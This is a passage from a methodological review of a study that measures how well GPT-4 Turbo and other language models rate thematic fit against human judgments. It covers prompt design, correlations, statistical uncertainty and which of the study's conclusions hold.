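| Location | 274 | place of the event | 58 students |
| Instrument | 248 | tool used | the same 58 students |

All four sets are in English. The last two come from Ferretti's study. In the McRae set, each verb-noun pair usually appears twice, once for each role. For example, "principal" is rated 6.3 out of 7 as the one who dismisses somebody and 2.0 as the one dismissed.

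The eight prompts combine three choices:

- *Reasoning.* The model either rated the noun at once or first worked through its properties and those the role calls for.
- *Input.* The model saw either the bare words or a sentence. In the second case it wrote five sentences with the verb and noun, checked that each made sense and rated the noun in each, and the script averaged the ratings.
- *Output.* The model gave either a number from 0 to 1 or one of five labels, which the script turned into 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

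These changes are much larger than rewording. Step-by-step prompts let the model reason at greater length, sentences add information that may be wrong, and labels change the scoring. The design therefore shows how much scores depend on the way answers are elicited, but not how much paraphrasing one of the eight prompts would change them.

Switching the input to sentences also means averaging five ratings. Averaging removes some noise and gives 21 possible values instead of five, so fewer items tie. If sentences had raised the scores everywhere, the averaging could have been the reason.

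### GPT-4 Turbo against earlier systems

The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's Spearman correlation with the human ratings, beside that of the best earlier system in the study's comparison. The three figures for each version are the lowest, mean and highest over the eight prompts.

| Set | 2024 version | 2026 revision | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.43, 0.60, 0.77 | 0.46, 0.59, 0.69 | 0.46 |
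| Instrument | 0.63, 0.68, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.63, 0.70 | 0.48 |
| McRae | 0.33, 0.44, 0.51 | 0.54, 0.59, 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Padó | 0.28, 0.47, 0.56 | 0.35, 0.47, 0.59 | 0.59 |

In the revision, GPT-4 Turbo leads under nearly every prompt on three of the sets. Its lowest score on Location only ties with the best earlier system, but its mean is 0.13 higher. Picking the best of eight prompts can't explain the first version's lead of 0.77 to 0.46, because luck would have added at most about 0.04 if all eight prompts had been equally good.

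The comparison leaves out one strong competitor on Instrument. Santus, Chersoni and colleagues reached 0.50 in *Measuring Thematic Fit with Distributional Feature Overlap* (2017), using a system based on counts of which words occur together in parsed text. GPT-4 Turbo scores just below that with its worst prompt in the revision, but the model's mean of 0.63 is well above it. Several of the earlier systems gave no score for 6% or 7% of the instrument items, so the correlations don't all cover exactly the same words.

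On Padó, the score depends heavily on the prompt. With 414 items, the 95% interval is 0.26 to 0.43 around the lowest score in the revision and 0.52 to 0.65 around the highest. These intervals do not overlap, so the choice of items is unlikely to explain the gap between the two prompts. Chance could easily produce a difference as small as 0.58 against 0.59, however. Even if their ratings correlated at 0.8 with each other, two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about 70% of the time.

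The previous best score on Padó, 0.59, is the highest from several training runs of a 2022 system by Muthupari and colleagues. The average over those runs was 0.53. In 2024, Alshemali and colleagues claimed a new record on all four datasets, but on Padó they compared their best score, 0.56, with that average. Their best score was lower than the earlier best in the first version of their paper and tied with it in the revision. Their average was 0.47 in both versions, compared with 0.53 for the earlier system, so neither the best scores nor the averages support a record on Padó.

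The two versions also provide an unplanned test of how changing the prompts affects scores. The revision reworded the question and the labels and added a step to the reasoning prompt. The mean scores on Location and Padó hardly changed, but the mean on McRae rose by 0.15, and the lowest McRae score in the revision is higher than the highest in the first version. All eight prompts beat the best earlier system on McRae in the revision, compared with five in the first version, one of which led by just 0.01.

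The comparison can't isolate the effect of wording, because other things changed too. It does show that the range of scores across eight prompts does not cover all reasonable prompts. The eight share much of their phrasing, so changing the shared part can shift all eight scores together. By the formula for combined error, eight closely related prompts may give only as much information as far fewer independent ones.

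### Why two of the prompts failed on Padó

The full results from the first version show where the low scores came from.

| Prompt | Location | Instrument | McRae | Padó |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, words, number | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Simple, words, label | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Simple, sentences, number | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Simple, sentences, label | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
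| Step-by-step, words, number | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Step-by-step, words, label | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Step-by-step, sentences, number | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Step-by-step, sentences, label | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Six of the eight Padó scores lie between 0.52 and 0.56. The other two are both 0.28, and both come from step-by-step reasoning about bare words, the combination that gave the best results on Location. The mean of 0.47 therefore describes none of the eight prompts well, and a reader who saw only the range might think Padó scores were unstable with any change to the prompt.

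The likely cause is the unclear role codes mentioned earlier, such as "Arg1", which only the McRae and Padó prompts used. In the first reasoning step, the model had to state what properties the role should have. If it misread the code there, the mistake carried into every later step. Alshemali and colleagues read 50 chains of reasoning per set and found faults in 22 for Padó, 12 for McRae and none for the other two. A sentence shows who does what to whom, which may be why adding sentences brought the step-by-step scores on Padó back to normal.

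If this is right, the two low scores mostly reflect an unclear task rather than a lack of knowledge about events. The model scored much higher with the simple prompts, which used the same codes, so it could interpret the roles to some extent but lost this ability when it had to describe them.

The team also concluded that GPT-4 Turbo rated items better when its reasoning was good, but their counts only weakly support this. They counted a rating as good if it differed from the human average by no more than 25% of the scale, a threshold they chose after trying three.

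| Set and output | Good ratings after good reasoning | Good ratings after bad reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Padó, number | 15 of 28 | 8 of 22 |
| Padó, label | 20 of 28 | 8 of 22 |
| McRae, number | 20 of 38 | 9 of 12 |
| McRae, label | 22 of 38 | 9 of 12 |

The pattern is reversed on McRae. The clearest difference, for labels on Padó, has a $p$ of about 0.02, which would not be significant after correcting for four comparisons. With the two sets combined, the numeric ratings were good 53% of the time after good reasoning and 50% after bad reasoning.

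### Rankings and advice that depend on the model

The revision tested four models, including GPT-4.1. On the 1,444 items in McRae, GPT-4.1 scored 0.64 under two different prompts, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.54 under the first and 0.65 under the second. With that many items, the first gap is far too large to blame on the choice of items, but the second could easily be chance. Someone who ran only the first prompt would report a clear improvement from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.1, but would have found none with the second.

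The first version compared GPT-4 Turbo with CodeLlama 70B, an open model built for programming. Asking for labels instead of numbers changed GPT-4 Turbo's average by 0.03 or less on every set but lowered CodeLlama's by 0.12 to 0.18. On Location, with step-by-step reasoning about bare words, CodeLlama scored 0.48 when asked for numbers, slightly above the best earlier system, and 0.21 when asked for labels.

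Items that share a label are tied, which lowers the correlation somewhat, but GPT-4 Turbo used the same five labels without such a drop. Alshemali and colleagues say they have no solid explanation. For each prompt, an evaluator could start by counting CodeLlama's replies that did not follow the requested format and the items it gave the same label. If it called almost everything "High", the labels could not show whatever ranking it might otherwise have produced.

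CodeLlama scored near zero under several prompts on McRae and Padó. It often gave a noun the same rating as agent and as patient, which alone would make the correlation very weak on a set where most pairs appear in both roles. The finding is specific and useful, but it concerns one model from an older generation.

### Items that share a verb

The intervals above treat every item as independent, but many items share a verb. Padó's 414 items use only 18 verbs, the same layout as in the earlier example of clustering. The 1,444 McRae items use 146 verbs, or about ten items per verb.

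An error analysis by Santus and colleagues suggests that errors on Padó cluster by verb. They listed the 35 items on which a standard word-count method agreed least with people. Three verbs, "tell", "kill" and "see", accounted for 20 of them. If errors were spread evenly over the 18 verbs, any three would account for about six. On McRae, no verb had more than two of the worst 35 items. A language model is a different kind of system from a word-count method, so its errors may cluster less, or around other verbs.

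If marks for items with the same verb correlated at 0.1, the McRae items would be as informative as about 760 independent items, and the Padó items as informative as about 130. The intervals around the lowest and highest Padó scores would then widen to 0.18 to 0.50 and 0.45 to 0.70, which overlap. But the two prompts were tested on the same items, so a paired test is more suitable. Even with 130 items and a correlation of only 0.5 between the two prompts' ratings, $p$ would be about 0.001. The effect of the prompt on Padó therefore remains significant after allowing for clustering, but small differences between systems on that set do not.

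### Settings, answer keys and a retired model

The team chose the temperature and top-p, which limits the model's pick to the most probable tokens, by trying nine combinations on 20 of the instrument items. They ran these trials on GPT-3.5, an older model, and kept the combination with the highest correlation, 0.80. With 20 items, the 95% interval around 0.80 runs from 0.50 to 0.93, and all nine results fall inside it. At temperature zero, top-p should make almost no difference, because the software takes the most probable token anyway. Yet the three results at temperature zero were 0.77, 0.72 and 0.80, so the differences between combinations were probably mostly noise. The 20 items stayed in the test set, but they made up only 8% of one set and the settings performed similarly, so the choice can have given GPT-4 Turbo very little advantage.

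The answer key is a bigger concern. GPT-4 Turbo rated "razor" as a very good instrument for "cut", while people put it in the middle of the scale. The ratings may have differed because, as described earlier, the students rated frequency and the model rated fit. Few people cut things with a razor, but a sharp blade fits the role well. This explanation is simpler than that of Alshemali and colleagues, who take the difference as a sign that instruments demand more complex reasoning than locations. Rerunning the Instrument set with the students' question would show how much of the disagreement comes from the mismatch between frequency and fit.

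Differences in scores between the sets are also weak evidence of which roles a model knows best. Many nouns in the McRae set were chosen because they fit at least one role very well, so some verbs have no poor fits for a given role. Ranking several good fits is harder than separating good fits from bad ones, so this choice of nouns could explain a lower correlation on McRae than on Location.

The team mentions agreement between raters as a ceiling on the scores. For Padó, that ceiling is probably well above the best result, 0.59. According to the paper's first version, each rating is an average over seven people. If two raters' scores correlated at only 0.20, the best possible model would still score about 0.80, and at 0.40 it would score about 0.91. Disagreement among raters therefore can't explain most of the gap between 0.59 and a perfect score.

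OpenAI retired GPT-4 Turbo before the work was complete, so some of the follow-up tests used a successor. With a simple prompt, sentences and numbers, the successor scored 0.42 on Instrument, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4 Turbo. The gap may be due to chance, but it means the follow-up results aren't directly comparable with the main ones. Adding definitions of the roles to the prompt helped one model but not its successor. Similarly, *On the Role of Semantic Proto-roles in Semantic Analysis* reports that GPT-4o sometimes labelled roles less accurately when the prompt included extra information about the participants' properties. An evaluator therefore can't assume that explaining a role more fully will raise the score.

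### Limits the team stated, and later work

Alshemali and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They warn that their datasets are small (too small for prompt optimisation), that other prompts might give very different results, and that they had limited money and time to try more. They note that OpenAI does not disclose its training data, so GPT-4 Turbo may have been trained on the ratings, which have been public for decades. They also advise against drawing universal conclusions until someone repeats the work in a diverse set of languages, and ask others to rerun it on newer models.

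The closest later work tests related abilities. In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) had six models write sets of four English sentences that differ only in the agent and should range from clearly plausible to clearly implausible. For example, a goalie, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina catches a soccer ball. Their prompts include thematic fit as a hint, but people and models judged the whole event.

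Newer models' results still depended heavily on the prompting procedure. GPT-5.1 produced high-quality sets for 16.7% of 60 verbs with a basic prompt and for 75.0% when it could reason in writing and revise its work after feedback. GPT-5.1 was also the main judge, which may have inflated the gain. When models judged sentences that people had rated, the best model correctly placed only 57% of the somewhat implausible ones, the type on which people disagreed most. With only 30 such sentences, the 95% interval is roughly 39% to 73%. Thematic fit sets contain many such borderline cases, and a good overall correlation can hide poor results on them.

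*Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) tested knowledge of events in Turkish. In a phrase like "the bodyguard of the model who ran away from reporters", either person could be the one who ran, but the model is more likely. Across 40 sentences, the choices of 86 Turkish speakers shifted strongly towards the more plausible reading. The choices of three language models shifted weakly, inconsistently or in the wrong direction.

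The paper's subtitle, that large language models "do not" succeed at this, is broader than the evidence supports. Two of the three models were small, and none was a leading commercial system. All three were scored from the probabilities of two continuations, while people answered a question. The result is a reason to test thematic fit in Turkish, but it can't show how such a test would turn out.

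*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox (2025)* warns that after a model was trained on English ratings of how familiar words are, its ratings became gradually worse in Spanish, German and Dutch.

### Which conclusions hold

| Conclusion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's ratings track human ratings in English | Stands | The correlation was positive on every set under all eight prompts in both versions |
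| It beats earlier systems on Location and Instrument | Stands | Its mean is well ahead in both versions |
| No single prompt form is best for every set | Stands | The best form on Location was the worst on Padó |
| It beats earlier systems on McRae | Needs more prompts | All eight revised prompts support this, but only five of the first eight |
| It sets a record on Padó | Needs more prompts | Its best prompt only ties, and its mean is lower |
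| Labels suit GPT-4 Turbo and numbers suit CodeLlama | Needs more prompts | The first version tried one set of labels, and GPT-4 Turbo's gain was tiny |
| Step-by-step reasoning helps when the role's name is clear | Needs more items | Only two sets have such names, and GPT-4 Turbo gained on just one |
| Good reasoning leads to good ratings | Needs more items | The two sets that could test this point in opposite directions |
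| Language models know how well nouns fit roles | Needs more languages and models | The evidence covers four models in English |

The conclusions that need more prompts are the easiest to settle. An evaluator could write ten paraphrases of the simplest prompt, with the role codes spelled out as "agent" and "patient", and run them on all 2,380 items, which takes 23,800 short replies per model. Running ten paraphrases of the step-by-step prompt would then show whether step-by-step prompting changes scores on each set more than wording does.

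Adding items or languages requires new panels of raters, who should answer the same question as the models. New items for the Padó dataset should use new verbs.
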